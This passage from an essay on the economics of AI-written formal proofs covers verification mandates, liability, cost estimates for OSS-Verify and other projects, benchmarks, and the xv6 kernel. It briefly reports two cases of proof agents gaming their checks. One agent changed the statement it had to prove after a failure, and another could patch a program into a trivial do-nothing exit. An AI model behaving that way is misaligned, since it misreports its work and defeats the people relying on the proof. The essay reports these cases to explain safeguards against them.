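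The available figures support Kleppmann's reply that a specification is "vastly easier and quicker" to write than a proof. On seL4, the proof took about 22 times as much work as the specification. CompCert, a verified C compiler, has around 32,000 lines of proof and 4,000 lines defining the languages involved, according to Donaldson. The ratio of proof to specification is higher than eight to one, because some of those languages are internal to the compiler and users don't need to trust their definitions. But both programs belong to Galois's favourable niche, so they are poor evidence about payroll software. And once a machine writes the proof, a firm will care less about whether a specification is quicker to write than a proof, and more about whether it is quicker to write than the program.

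In *Are we formal proofs yet?*, Spiwack (2026) wrote the specifications for a small SAT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula can be made true, and let an agent write nearly all the code and proofs. The solver's specification was simple, but the proof depended on an invariant about 50 lines long, which he got wrong and had to revise. The parser and command-line interface had no real specification. The work went considerably faster than writing the program and its proof by hand would have, but he thinks just writing the program would have been faster still. He estimates that the proofs cost roughly a hundred times as much to generate as the code. Proof therefore still accounted for most of the generation cost, while writing specifications and reading the generated code took up much of his own time. This was one small project by a specialist, but the comparison with just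 writing the program is the one that matters to a firm.

De Moura replies that failed proofs improve specifications by exposing wrong assumptions. This is also an empirical claim, and it has some support. Failed proofs exposed mistakes in seL4's specification, and Spiwack's agent produced helpful counterexamples when it couldn't prove something. Donaldson saw a similar benefit from formalization without a large proof. His group built a small formal model of the control-flow rules in SPIR-V, a standard language for graphics processors, and compared it with the official text, the test suites and the judgement of engineers at Google. Each disagreement revealed a mistake somewhere, and the standard now uses the group's simpler rules.

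A proof attempt can expose a mistake only if the mistake blocks the proof. The specification that an empty list satisfied was too weak to cause a failure. If the payroll program and its specification both put Sunday night shifts in the wrong week, the proof will succeed. An agent can also respond to a failure by changing the statement it has to prove. Spiwack caught his agent doing this, and he recommends keeping the important statements separate from the proofs so that a person can notice if they change.

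## The case that verification would still have to be required

Even if AI makes both specifications and proofs cheap, a firm may decline to verify its software because most of the harm from its bugs falls on other people. On this view, firms will verify too little at almost any price unless a mandate or some other rule forces them to account for that harm.

### Why firms would verify too little

*Software is Infrastructure* (Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues, 2025) recalls major software failures of the past forty years and argues that their cost justifies formal verification. But the public bore much of that cost, which is the externality Kleppmann concedes.

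*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models firms that use AI agents and must decide how much of the agents' work to check. Its reasoning applies to formal proof, though that isn't the paper's subject. A firm keeps adding checks until the next one would cost more than it saves the firm. If the firm bears only part of the loss from a failure, it stops sooner than it would if it bore the whole loss. The paper concludes that verification is "chronically under-supplied whenever liability is imperfect". The firm's share of the loss shrinks towards zero when enforcement is lax, or when the harm is spread over many people and appears late. A leaked customer database, for example, may do a little harm to each of a million people, years later, and few of them could trace that harm to the firm.

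In this model, cheaper checking leads firms to check more, but it also increases the amount of checking worth doing, so a gap between the two remains. For example, a firm might prove that its messaging app never crashes but not that the app keeps messages private.

The gap is wider for shared open-source software, because each user can wait for someone else to pay for the proof. Strange Attractor's *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* predicts that cheaper proofs will solve only part of this free-rider problem.

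Customers could pay a firm more for verified software, but only if they can tell what the firm proved. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is very optimistic about the technique, yet gains little confidence from hearing that a system is "formally verified". People trusted CompCert and seL4 because researchers had staked their reputations on them, reviewers had examined them and other projects had built on them. Keles guesses that AI has since multiplied the volume of supposedly verified software by a thousand, which is too much for anyone to examine that way.

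Nethermind's *Formal Verification and the Economics of Correctness* makes a similar criticism, although the company sells verification for blockchain software. In November 2025 attackers took roughly $128 million from Balancer, a cryptocurrency trading protocol, despite formal verification work on parts of it.

Customers who can't tell a strong proof from an empty one will pay the same for both, so a firm that spends money on a strong one loses out to competitors that don't. Economists call this a market for lemons, after used cars whose faults only the seller knows about.

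### When a mandate would help

Suppose verifying a hypothetical product would save its maker $50,000 in expected losses and save other people $450,000. If the maker gets no other benefit, it will pay for verification only if the full cost is below $50,000, even though society gains whenever the cost is below $500,000.

| Full cost of verification | Net gain to the firm | Net gain to society | What the firm does unasked | What a mandate would add |
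|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4,000,000 | –$3,950,000 | –$3,500,000 | Nothing | A waste of $3,500,000 |
| $300,000 | –$250,000 | $200,000 | Nothing | A gain of $200,000 |
| $30,000 | $20,000 | $470,000 | Verifies | Nothing |

A fall in cost therefore strengthens the case for a mandate until verification is cheap enough for the firm to choose it voluntarily. At a cost of $60,000, a mandate would bring society a net gain of $440,000 and leave the firm only $10,000 worse off. At $49,000, the firm would verify without a mandate.

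Free proofs could leave the product in that range. If the proof accounts for $240,000 of the $300,000, the remaining $60,000 would still deter the firm, and the case for a mandate would be stronger.

The example assumes that verification removes the whole expected loss and that no cheaper measure, such as rewriting the product in a safer language, would do the same. It also assumes that everyone knows the figures, that the firm saves nothing on testing, and that customers pay no extra for a verified product. Savings on testing or a higher price would lead the firm to verify sooner. The example treats verification as all or nothing, but a firm that can choose how much to prove may stop too early even when proofs are very cheap. Finally, the example assumes that the mandate costs nothing to run and uses a sound specification, which opponents of mandates would dispute.

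The example also covers only one product. Suppose a smaller product causes a tenth of the harm, divided in the same way. Its maker would verify it voluntarily only if that cost less than $5,000, while society would gain at any cost below $50,000. At $30,000, only the maker of the smaller product would need a mandate. Smaller programs usually cost less to verify, which reduces this effect. Still, falling costs may shift the case for a mandate towards less harmful software instead of ending it.

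Liability changes the result by raising the firm's share of the loss. The firm verifies if s·L + R > C, where its share s is 0.1, the total loss L is $500,000, the savings R are zero and C is the cost of verification. If the law made the firm pay for all the harm, s would rise to 1, and the firm would verify at any cost below $500,000, which is exactly when society gains. It would then verify at a cost of $300,000 without being required to. Making it pay for half of other people's losses wouldn't be enough at that cost, because it would stand to lose only $275,000. Full liability also works poorly on a firm that can't pay, since a start-up with $100,000 in the bank can lose no more than that, however large the damages.

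### Who wants to require proof, and of what

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) make the most far-reaching proposal, in *Provably safe systems*. They worry about AI systems that become more capable than people, and argue that even such a system can't do what is provably impossible. Just as a company must satisfy the FDA, the US drug regulator, before it sells a drug, the developer of a potentially harmful AI would have to prove that the AI meets safety standards agreed on by society. Enforcement would be automatic, because the law would require every provider of sufficiently powerful hardware to ensure that the hardware runs only code carrying a proof of compliance.

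Tegmark and Omohundro would begin with nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories, then move to the chips that run advanced AI and the factories that make them. They also see value in proofs for everyday cybersecurity and privacy, but the mandate they describe covers potentially harmful AI and powerful hardware, so a payroll company wouldn't have to prove anything about its software.

*Provably safe systems* predicts that AI will prove properties of programs "vastly faster and better" than was possible in 2023, while people keep control of the specification with AI's help. The paper's plan depends on this because it requires verified systems quickly and at scale. In the paper's view, cheap proof makes a mandate practicable, but the mandate isn't conditional on a low price. The paper argues that provably safe infrastructure is worth "possibly large amounts of expense" because human survival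 is at stake. A firm can lose no more than it owns, so its share of the losses from a catastrophe on that scale is close to zero. There is therefore an enormous range of costs at which society would gain from a proof but the firm would not.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a less specific requirement, although Tegmark and Omohundro are among its co-authors. Above some threshold of risk or capability, developers would have to show with high confidence that their systems are safe. Society could then mandate a level of safety, such as a maximum yearly frequency for accidents of a given size. The paper ranks verification methods from 0 to 10, with formal proof at level 9, and says that strong guarantees need level 8 or above. A developer could reach level 8 without a proof, by testing with a mathematical bound on how much is left uncovered. The paper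 concentrates on the technical problem and leaves the politics largely to others.

Dalrymple and colleagues think AI could automate much of the specialist labour that proofs require. They add that once researchers have satisfactory specifications and scalable methods, each new AI system should cost much less to verify, which would reduce the incentive to skip verification. Miyazono (2025), in *Set Laws AI Must Prove It's Following*, also expects AI to make up for the shortage of specialists.

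That is as close as either proposal comes to saying that cheap proof weakens the case for mandates, and Dalrymple and colleagues still want to put the burden on developers. Nobody appears to have argued explicitly in print that cheap proof makes mandates unnecessary. That claim is an inference from forecasts such as Kleppmann's, and so is the claim that falling costs would strengthen the case for a mandate before weakening it.

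### Weak specifications and box-ticking

If a law required only that software be "formally verified", firms could satisfy it with the weakest specification it accepted. The payroll company might prove only that its program never crashes. AI would make this kind of minimal compliance cheaper, because it can prove trivial statements even more easily than useful ones.

Regulators could write the specification themselves, but then any mistake in it would become law. If the official specification for an encryption library set no rule about timing, every supplier's library could comply and still leak secret keys. A supplier that wanted to do better would have to pay for the extra work. Firms would also have a strong incentive to influence the specification. *Provably safe systems* warns that corporations have become increasingly successful at regulatory capture, or bending regulators to their own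 interests.

Techdirt's *Move Over, Software Developers* (2023) objects on principle to a US government proposal to hold developers to a legal duty of care. It argues that the proposal would amount to dictating how software is written, and that this raises a free-speech problem under the First Amendment because software is a form of writing. The objection applies to some forms of liability as well as to mandates, since a court would have to decide how a careful developer would have written the program.

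A mandate could also require a proof that nobody can produce. Tegmark and Omohundro imagine DNA synthesis machines that won't operate without a proof of safety. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, replies that proving DNA safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Until then, the requirement would effectively ban the machines. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* is similarly sceptical about safety proofs for machines that act in the physical world. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest proving only that a synthesizer cannot make certain pathogens. That is much easier to specify, but it gives no protection against pathogens the specification leaves out.

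For most software, the benefit of a proof may never justify the effort. Nethermind acknowledges this, although it has an interest in saying the opposite. Old programs would be the hardest to verify because, as the US National Academies point out, formal methods work best on software designed with proofs in mind.

### Narrower requirements, liability and disclosure

Supporters of mandates can meet many of these objections by limiting the requirement to critical components. Nethermind thinks the case is clearest for code that everything else trusts by default, such as cryptographic routines. Galois considers this kind of code the easiest to specify, and failures in it spread to every system that relies on it. Nethermind also thinks a regulator protecting citizens' funds could reasonably ask for the standard of assurance that other critical industries already meet. A proof would suit a regulator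 well because anyone can recheck it with the proof checker instead of relying on the last reviewer's judgement.

A narrow mandate would also prevent less harm. In Nethermind's field, about 80% of the losses in 2025 began outside the blockchain code, for example with stolen keys or attackers who tricked staff, so proofs about the code would not have stopped them.

Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm its product causes whether or not it was careless. This requires no official specification, and no court has to decide how the firm should have written the program, which answers part of Techdirt's objection. The firm can verify the product, test it more thoroughly or withdraw it, whichever costs least. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* argues that strict liability and compulsory insurance would create demand for verification, and that software companies would start to compete on their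 ability to cover losses.

But liability works only if victims can trace the harm to a firm that can afford to pay. Attempts to pass general liability laws for software developers have also mostly faltered in the United States, though they have succeeded in the European Union, according to Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*.

Disclosure would be a lighter requirement. Keles wants every claim of formal verification to state what has been proved, what has not, and what the proof assumes. A law could require this of any firm that advertises its software as verified, without forcing anyone to verify their software. Firms would find it harder to pass off an empty proof as a strong one, at least to customers who could understand the statement or pay someone to read it.

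Disclosure does nothing for people who never bought the product. Suppose customers receive $150,000 of the $450,000 that verification saves others in the invented example. Even if they understood the disclosure perfectly and paid the full $150,000 extra, the firm would verify voluntarily only if the cost were below $200,000, so it would still refuse at $300,000.

### What existing rules require

Certification schemes have given credit for formal methods for years but rarely require them. The Common Criteria have seven levels of assurance. Level 6 requires a formal model of the product's security policy, and level 7 adds a formal specification and a formal high-level design, with a proof that the two correspond. Neither level requires a proof about the code itself, like the one seL4 has. A supplier has to reach one of these levels only if a government or another buyer insists on it.

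Aviation regulators in the United States and Europe accept DO-178C, a standard for aircraft software. Its 2011 supplement, DO-333, lets a manufacturer use formal analysis in place of some reviews and tests. The manufacturer must show that its method is sound, justify its assumptions and still run some tests on the real hardware. De Moura's hope that proofs will shorten certification therefore has some basis in existing rules, although the remaining tests limit the time they can save.

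DO-333 increases R, the firm's savings on testing and review. Yet fourteen years later, Kleppmann still described formal methods as uncommon among engineers who work on aircraft and medical devices. These savings seem not to have been enough while proofs needed scarce specialists. If AI makes the proofs cheap, the same savings could persuade many more manufacturers without any change in the rules.

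The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act covers a much wider range of ordinary software. It applies in full from December 2027, with fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Products must have a level of security appropriate to their risks, and manufacturers may not sell them with known exploitable vulnerabilities. The Act requires a risk assessment and test reports but not proof, though a manufacturer could submit a proof as supporting evidence.

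Parts of the Act resemble the narrower alternatives to a general mandate. It lists "important" products, including browsers, password managers, operating systems and firewalls, and "critical" ones such as smartcards. Regulators could start from those lists if they wanted to require proof for critical components. Manufacturers must also give users information about a product's security properties, though not a formal specification. But the Act exempts the organisations that look after open-source software from its fines, so it puts little financial pressure on those best placed to verify a shared library.

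When an independent body certifies a product, the manufacturer needs further approval for any change that may affect compliance. A firm whose agents repaired a proof overnight could still have to wait for the certifier. Certifiers must also watch for changes in the "generally acknowledged state of the art" that suggest an approved product may no longer comply. If proofs became normal for cryptographic libraries, certifiers might begin to expect them without any new law. This is an inference from the wording of the Act, which sets no such expectation now.

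The main AI bills before the US Congress rely on evaluations. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three of them: the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. Each would create a regulator to set up evaluations of advanced AI and give the government power to block dangerous models. MONITOR would also require approval before release, which is close to Tegmark and Omohundro's drug-approval model but without their requirement for a proof.

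The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in July, uses "verification" to mean assessment by licensed organizations, not formal proof. These "independent verification organizations" judge whether a developer has done enough to reduce catastrophic risk. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh that risk, which no proof checker could decide. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* summarises the main duties as independent audits and transparency reports.

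A coalition campaigning for binding AI rules made much the same demand in September 2026, when it wrote to the Senate calling for mandatory safety standards set by government, along with independent evaluations and audits. The coalition did not mention proof in the letter, which Americans for Responsible Innovation published (ARI, 2026). One signatory is the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded.

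## How far AI has cut the cost of writing proofs

All three views assume AI is making proofs much cheaper, and they differ only on the consequences. But few figures measure the drop in cost directly. Most compare an AI's work with an estimate of how long people would have needed, and that estimate often comes from a company that sells AI or verification.

The largest trial is OSS-Verify, which Anthropic published on 22 October 2026. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which studies the security risks of AI models, ran it with Theorem, a verification start-up. Both companies gain if people believe that AI can verify software cheaply. This interest matters much more for claims about cost and usefulness than for whether the theorems hold, because a proof checker can confirm the proofs regardless of who wrote them.

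### From a fuzz test to a theorem

OSS-Verify avoids the work of writing specifications by using tests that already exist. Google's OSS-Fuzz project tests open-source libraries by fuzzing them, which means feeding them random inputs to make them crash. Each library comes with at least one fuzz harness, a small program that takes a string of random bytes and passes it to the library. A harness for a compression library might compress the bytes, decompress the result, and crash on purpose if the output differs from the original. A fuzzer can run this harness billions of times and still try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, because the number of different inputs just under 64 megabytes long has more than 150 million digits.

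*Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes how OSS-Verify turns the harness into a theorem about all those inputs. A compiler combines the harness and the library into one program for RISC-V, a family of processors with an open instruction set. It also inserts checks that make the program crash if it touches memory it shouldn't or does something whose result C leaves undefined. Without these checks, the program might corrupt some data and carry on. The compiled program contains every library routine it uses, so its behaviour depends only on its machine code, the processor and the operating system.

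Theorem supplies the environment model, which covers RISC-V instructions and Linux processes. Software then combines the model with the machine code and generates the statement to prove:

for every input x smaller than 64 MB, and every environment e the model allows, the program exits normally when it runs on x in e.

Here e covers how Linux responds to the program's requests and where it places data in memory. A normal exit means no crash, no memory error and no failed assertion. For the compression harness, the theorem therefore also guarantees that decompression recovers the original bytes.

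Nobody writes any part of this statement by hand. An agent running Claude writes a proof in Rocq, and Rocq's proof checker accepts or rejects it. Because the theorem is about machine code, nobody has to assume that the compiler worked correctly. Removing that assumption took the seL4 team about two extra person-years. But a user who compiles the same library for a different processor gets different machine code, which the proof doesn't cover.

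If the program can crash, the theorem is false and no proof exists. The agent then patches the library, the software generates a new theorem for the patched program, and the agent tries again. The agent could cheat by patching the program to do nothing and exit, since such a program is the easiest to prove crash-free. Anthropic and Theorem therefore penalised patches and gave the agent extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects. They also logged and audited every patch, so this part of the process still needs people.

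### What the agents proved

Claude completed proofs for 239 entry points, the functions where a harness starts, in 123 libraries. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The Russian technology site OpenNET reports in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) that the proofs total about 180 million lines of Rocq, with about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction.

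These numbers don't quite match, because 239 proofs of 600,000 lines each would come to about 143 million lines. A few very long proofs could explain the difference, as could repeated proofs of patched programs. Keles gives a much higher total, a billion lines, and links to Anthropic's page for it. Both totals could be right if the larger one includes drafts that the agents threw away. The difference affects cost because a firm would pay for the discarded lines too.

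By writing proofs, the agents found hundreds of bugs in libraries already tested by fuzzing, an established and much cheaper method that had missed them. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. Others appear only when the input is tens of megabytes long, which fuzzers are unlikely to try.

However, the theorem covers only programs that do one thing at a time with a fixed amount of memory, and only the calls that the harness makes. Lim and colleagues propose harnesses that cover every legal use of a library, but they expect these to be harder to prove because the agent would have to reason about call sequences of any length. OSS-Verify's costs are therefore for proving a fairly easy kind of theorem.

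The 239 are the successes from a larger set. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic is publishing specifications for targets that its agents could not prove, along with proofs for targets that needed no code changes. A firm that paid for the same work would have to allow for the chance of getting no proof.

The project also included two attempts at stronger theorems. In one, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib follows the published standard for the format. In the other, it wrote an interpreter for part of Python and proved in Verus, an automatic verifier, that the interpreter matches a formal description of Python's behaviour. The team ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs through this interpreter and the standard one, and the results agreed 99.95% of the time. OpenNET describes the remaining differences, which would number about 850, as known edge cases. Finding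 them required testing, at additional cost, because the proof only covers whether the interpreter matches the formal description, not whether it matches the standard interpreter.

### From lines of proof to dollars

AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text usually a few characters long, and the price depends on how the model uses it. A leading model from Anthropic costs $4 per million tokens of new input and $20 per million tokens of output (Franzen 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*). An agent resends much of the same text at every step, so Anthropic offers to store it for $5 per million tokens and charges $0.20 per million each time the model rereads it.

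*Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026) uses a sensible method for turning tokens into dollars. It counts each type of token separately, bills the model's reasoning as output, and applies one price list to every run, so that a price cut halfway through doesn't look like a better method. If O, I, W and R are the millions of tokens the model writes, reads as new input, stores and rereads, the cost in dollars at Opus 5.5's prices is

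20·O + 4·I + 5·W + 0.2·R.

The most important assumption in a rough estimate for OSS-Verify is that Claude uses as many output tokens per line of Rocq as it used per line of Lean when it formalized Fermat's Last Theorem. The estimate also assumes that the agent stores all its new input, which makes I zero.

| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of proof per program | 600,000 | OpenNET's figure |
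| Output tokens per line of proof | 460 | The Fermat run: 6 billion tokens for 13 million lines |
| Tokens stored per output token | 4 | Assumed |
| Tokens reread per output token | 100 | Assumed |
| Machine instructions per program | 18,000 | OpenNET's figure |
| Machine instructions per line of C | 5 | Assumed |

The agent would write 276 million tokens per proof, which would cost about $5,500. Under these assumptions, storing text and rereading it would each add about the same amount, for a total of about $16,600. The program would correspond to 3,600 lines of C, so the proof would cost about $4.60 per line.

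This figure could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Output alone would cost $1.50 per line. If the agents wrote a billion lines instead of 180 million, the cost would rise to about $26 per line. That would double if the compiler's extra checks produced ten instructions for each line of C instead of five. A reasonable range is therefore $1.50 to $50 per line.

By comparison, the proof work specific to seL4 cost about $175 per line at the 2014 rate. The central estimate for OSS-Verify is about 38 times lower, and the highest is three or four times lower. But the difference reflects what was proved as well as what AI saved. The seL4 proof established that the kernel does everything its specification requires, while most of the OSS-Verify proofs establish only that one use of a library never crashes.

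A recent Google project allows a rough cost estimate for a more demanding theorem. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used agents to prove security properties of libsignal, the code that encrypts messages in the Signal app. One is forward secrecy, meaning that an attacker who steals the current keys still can't read earlier messages. The proofs apply to the unmodified machine code and run to about 6.5 million lines of Lean. At the same number of tokens per line and the same prices, they would cost about $180,000, or a little over one person-year at the 2014 rate. Google's agents may use tokens quite differently, so this is only a rough guide to the scale. Even if the true figure were several times higher, a large company could easily afford it for such widely used software.

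None of these figures includes the cost of people's time. If all fifteen authors listed on Anthropic's page had worked on OSS-Verify full time for four weeks, they would have spent 60 person-weeks, or about a day and a quarter per proof. That time would cost much less than the tokens. But this estimate leaves out any earlier work on the model of RISC-V and Linux, just as the $175 for seL4 leaves out nine person-years spent on tools.

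People's time probably makes up a larger share of the cost when a project has one difficult target instead of hundreds of similar ones. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes a proof of the small kernel xv6. The researchers wrote prompts that were, in total, about three times as long as the paper.

### How fast the price is falling

A proof that a firm can't afford this year may become affordable when the next model appears. Opus 5.5 costs 20% less than its predecessor, Opus 5, for both input and output. Anthropic also cut the price of rereading stored text from $0.50 to $0.20 per million tokens. With the token mix in the table, a proof that costs $16,600 on Opus 5.5 would have cost about $27,600 on Opus 5. Three-quarters of this 40% saving comes from cheaper rereading, because a proof agent repeatedly consults the same definitions and earlier results.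 Franzen reports Anthropic's claim that typical workloads cost about 40% less, partly because Opus 5.5 needs fewer tokens to finish a task. If it needed fewer tokens for proofs too, the saving would be larger than the 40% calculated here.

Smaller models cost less per token. *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* tested three models, including Gemini-3.5-Flash, which costs $9 per million output tokens, $1.50 per million new input tokens and $0.15 per million reread tokens. At those prices, the same mix of tokens would cost about $8,300, half as much as with Opus 5.5. But a weaker model might need many more attempts or never find the proof. A firm would save most by giving routine proof obligations to a cheap model and difficult ones to an expensive model.

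Reusing proofs could also cut costs by reducing the number of tokens needed. In OSS-Verify, each program includes its own copy of shared routines, such as those for memory allocation. Lim and colleagues list reusing proofs across shared dependencies among the improvements still to be made. Reuse would help most with the common libraries that de Moura wants to verify first.

### Savings in people's time

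Other projects report how much labour AI saved, which is closer to what a firm wants to know. But these figures depend on how long the work would have taken people without AI, which is usually estimated.

Philipp used AI to develop security software in SPARK, a restricted form of the Ada programming language with its own automatic verifier, GNATprove. The software has 49,280 proof obligations, but that number reflects the size of the software more than the AI's contribution, because GNATprove typically proves most obligations in a SPARK project without help. Philipp reports that supervision cost 20 to 40 times less. The wide range suggests that the baseline was estimated, and Philipp has a natural interest in the project's success. The figure also doesn't include the bill for tokens. If supervision once took 200 days, the firm would now pay for five to ten days plus the AI.

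Theorem claims a much larger reduction in effort in *lf-lean*. Its models translated *Logical Foundations*, an introductory textbook on verified programming, from Rocq into Lean and proved the translations correct. The tool rocq-dove generated a correctness theorem for each of the book's 1,276 statements, and the models handled 97% of the statements, all but about 38, without help. Theorem says the project took about 2 person-days of human effort, roughly 300 times less than the 2.75 person-years it estimates the work would have taken by hand.

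Theorem made the estimate and benefits from it, but even if an expert could have done the translation in a tenth of the estimated time, the models would still have cut human effort by a factor of about 30. It is less clear what the figure means for other software, because the textbook already states everything formally and its proofs are mostly short, as it teaches beginners. The tool also derives each specification from existing Rocq code, which hardly any commercial software has. The result is good evidence for the cost of moving verified code from one proof assistant to another, but most firms don't have any verified code.

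Runtime Verification and the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain, built a pipeline that translates cryptographic libraries people already depended on from Rust into Lean. The aim is to prove that the code matches its mathematical specification. The libraries are part of systems that produce short cryptographic proofs that a long computation ran correctly. Runtime Verification's *From Rust Source Code to Mathematical Proof* warns that a bug in a single step can silently invalidate every proof such a system produces.

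The team applied the pipeline to eight pieces of code and recorded which proof obligations an AI prover completed automatically. This shows where AI can replace a specialist. Estimating the saving would also require knowing how long each of those obligations would have taken a person, and the hardest ones may account for most of the time. Runtime Verification also has mixed interests because it sells verification. It gains when customers think proofs have become affordable, but also when they think the work still needs experts.

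### Why an almost finished proof can still be expensive

Benchmarks don't rely on estimated baselines, because every model attempts the same tasks and is scored on how many it completes. The 2025 vericoding benchmark tested whether models could write code from 12,504 formal specifications and prove that the code met them. Models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. On a separate set of Dafny tasks that needed only the proof, the best score had risen from 68% to 96% in about a year.

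Most tasks in these early benchmarks were small, and success on small programs was a poor guide to success on larger ones. AutoVerus, an agent system using OpenAI's GPT-4o, proved 90% of a set of 150 small Rust programs. When researchers gave a similar system tasks from real projects, it completed 20% or less of the tasks from three of the projects. GPT-4o is now more than two years old, and agents have since proved theorems about the machine code of more than a hundred real libraries, but they still do better on isolated tasks than on whole projects.

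Vero, a benchmark from August 2026, measures that difference by testing agents on 43 whole repositories. The best agent proved about 87% of the individual specifications but proved everything in only 27 of the repositories, or 63%. If each specification had an independent 87% chance of success, an agent would prove everything in a ten-specification repository only about a quarter of the time (0.87¹⁰ ≈ 0.25). The best agent's rate was much higher, so its failures must be concentrated in the harder repositories, unless the repositories have only about three specifications each.

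An agent's success rate can overstate how much work it saves, because people have to prove whatever the agent can't, and those proofs may be the harder ones. Suppose a project has 100 specifications. The agent proves 87 that would each have taken a specialist a day, and fails on 13 that would each take four days. The project would take 139 days without AI and still takes 52 with it, a saving of 63%.

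For a firm with no specialists, one unproved obligation can be more expensive than all the others together. Let m be the cost of running the agent, q the chance that it finishes, and h the cost of hiring someone to complete the proof when it doesn't. The expected cost is

m + (1 − q)·h.

Suppose the agent costs $5,000 and a specialist, hired only if the agent fails, costs $100,000. With Vero's completion rate of 63%, the firm should expect to pay about $42,000, mostly for the specialist. Halving the price of tokens would save only $2,500, while raising the completion rate to 80% would save about $17,000, so this firm would gain far more from a more reliable model than from a cheaper one. Estimating the cost of a finished proof from an average score on individual specifications would give a figure that is much too low. If the firm instead abandoned the proof whenever the agent failed, it would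 spend only the $5,000, but about a third of the time it would get no guarantee.

A partial proof can still be useful. If the unproved specification concerns a rarely used feature, a firm might accept the risk and test that feature thoroughly. This works less well when other proofs depend on the missing result, because they then rest on an assumption that may be false.

*SWE-Proof* (2026), a benchmark published a month after Vero, covers smaller jobs. Models must resolve issues in real software and support each fix with a machine-checked proof. The benchmark divides all the input tokens a model uses by the number of issues it resolves, so the result includes tokens used in failed attempts. Claude Opus 4.8 used 517,000 input tokens per resolved issue without a supplied specification and 389,000 with one. At Opus 5.5's input price, those tokens would cost about $2.10 and $1.60 even if none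 were read from a cache, not counting output.

A specification reduced the input cost of a successful fix by about a quarter, or roughly fifty cents. Average input varied by no more than 22% across repeated runs in any setting, so the difference probably isn't due to chance. But if a programmer spends even ten minutes writing the specification, that time costs far more than the tokens saved. A firm would therefore need to value the specification for the guarantee it makes possible, not for the saving on the agent.

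### Dividing the proof's cost by the program's

The figures so far use different units: dollars per line, person-days saved and tokens per fix. One proposal would make projects easier to compare by reporting the cost of the proof divided by the cost of the implementation. With I as the cost of writing the program and ρ as the ratio, the program and its proof together cost

I + ρ·I = (1 + ρ)·I.

If the ratio of proof cost to code cost is 5, a verified program costs six times as much as the program alone, not counting specifications, auditing or maintenance. This ratio is more useful than the number of proof lines per line of code, because machine-written proofs can be extremely long without costing much.

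In the table, a line of C is priced at $35 for OSS-Verify, which is what the seL4 kernel's own code cost per line at the 2014 rate.

| Project | Cost of the program | Cost of the proof | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4, kernel-specific proof only | 2.2 person-years | 11 person-years | 5 |
| seL4, including reusable tools | 2.2 person-years | 20.5 person-years | 9 |
| OSS-Verify, if people wrote the library | $35 per line | $1.50–$50 per line | 0.04–1.4 |
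| Spiwack's SAT solver, written by an agent | Not given in dollars | Not given in dollars | About 100 |

OSS-Verify's ratio looks much better than seL4's, with a central estimate of about 0.13. An organisation that already has a handwritten library could prove that a harness never crashes, at a fraction of the cost of writing the library. This is encouraging for the many old libraries that people still maintain by hand. However, the figure applies to a weak theorem and leaves out failed targets.

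Spiwack's ratio is far worse than seL4's, even though an agent wrote the proof, because the agent also wrote the program, and the cost of writing programs has fallen even faster than the cost of proving them correct. At seL4's rates, people would write a 1,000-line program for $35,000 and prove it correct for $175,000. If an agent could write it for $50 and prove it correct for $5,000, the ratio of proof cost to programming cost would rise from 5 to 100, even though the cost of the proof would fall by a factor of 35.

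A firm's decision depends on whether s·L + R exceeds the dollar amount C, so the ratio alone doesn't show whether verification has become a worse deal. If the same bugs would cause the same losses, a $5,000 proof is a better buy than a $175,000 one, however little the program cost. The ratio matters more to a firm that generates a lot of code and throws most of it away. If it tries a hundred versions of a product and keeps one, proving them all at $5,000 each would cost $500,000, so it would do better to prove only the version it keeps.

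For the same $5,000, the agent could write the program a hundred times, and the firm could run the versions against each other to look for disagreements. That would catch many mistakes without a specification, though not the ones that all the versions share. AI has made testing and review cheaper too, which may reduce R, the amount a firm saves by replacing them with proof.

Further cuts in the price of proofs will also matter less than the first ones did. In the earlier example, the proof accounted for $170,000 of the $200,000 cost of verification. If AI makes the proof 38 times cheaper, as the central estimate for OSS-Verify suggests, making it free would save only another $4,500.

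## An operating system kernel verified with AI agents

Once a line of proof costs only a few cents, the cost of verification depends mostly on the work people still have to do. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (revised October 2026) contains the most detailed record of that work. In it, Frans Kaashoek and Nickolai Zeldovich, operating systems researchers at MIT, describe how they used AI agents to verify xv6, a small Unix-like operating system for teaching.

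xv6 is the closest modern counterpart to seL4, though the two kernels differ in kind. Heiser credits the small size of a microkernel with making seL4's proof possible. xv6 is even shorter, but it runs a file system and a disk driver inside the kernel, uses several processor cores at once, and lets interrupts stop the kernel partway through its work. Nor did anyone design it with proof in mind. A team including Bornholt, Torlak and Wang had earlier based a verified kernel called Hyperkernel on xv6, but they redesigned its interface to avoid unbounded loops so that a tool could prove it automatically.

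Kaashoek and Zeldovich verified xv6 with few changes. Apart from fixing bugs, they mainly removed or tightened features that help students debug their own changes. They gave up very little to make the kernel provable, whereas the seL4 team sacrificed some of their kernel's speed.

### From the processor to the console

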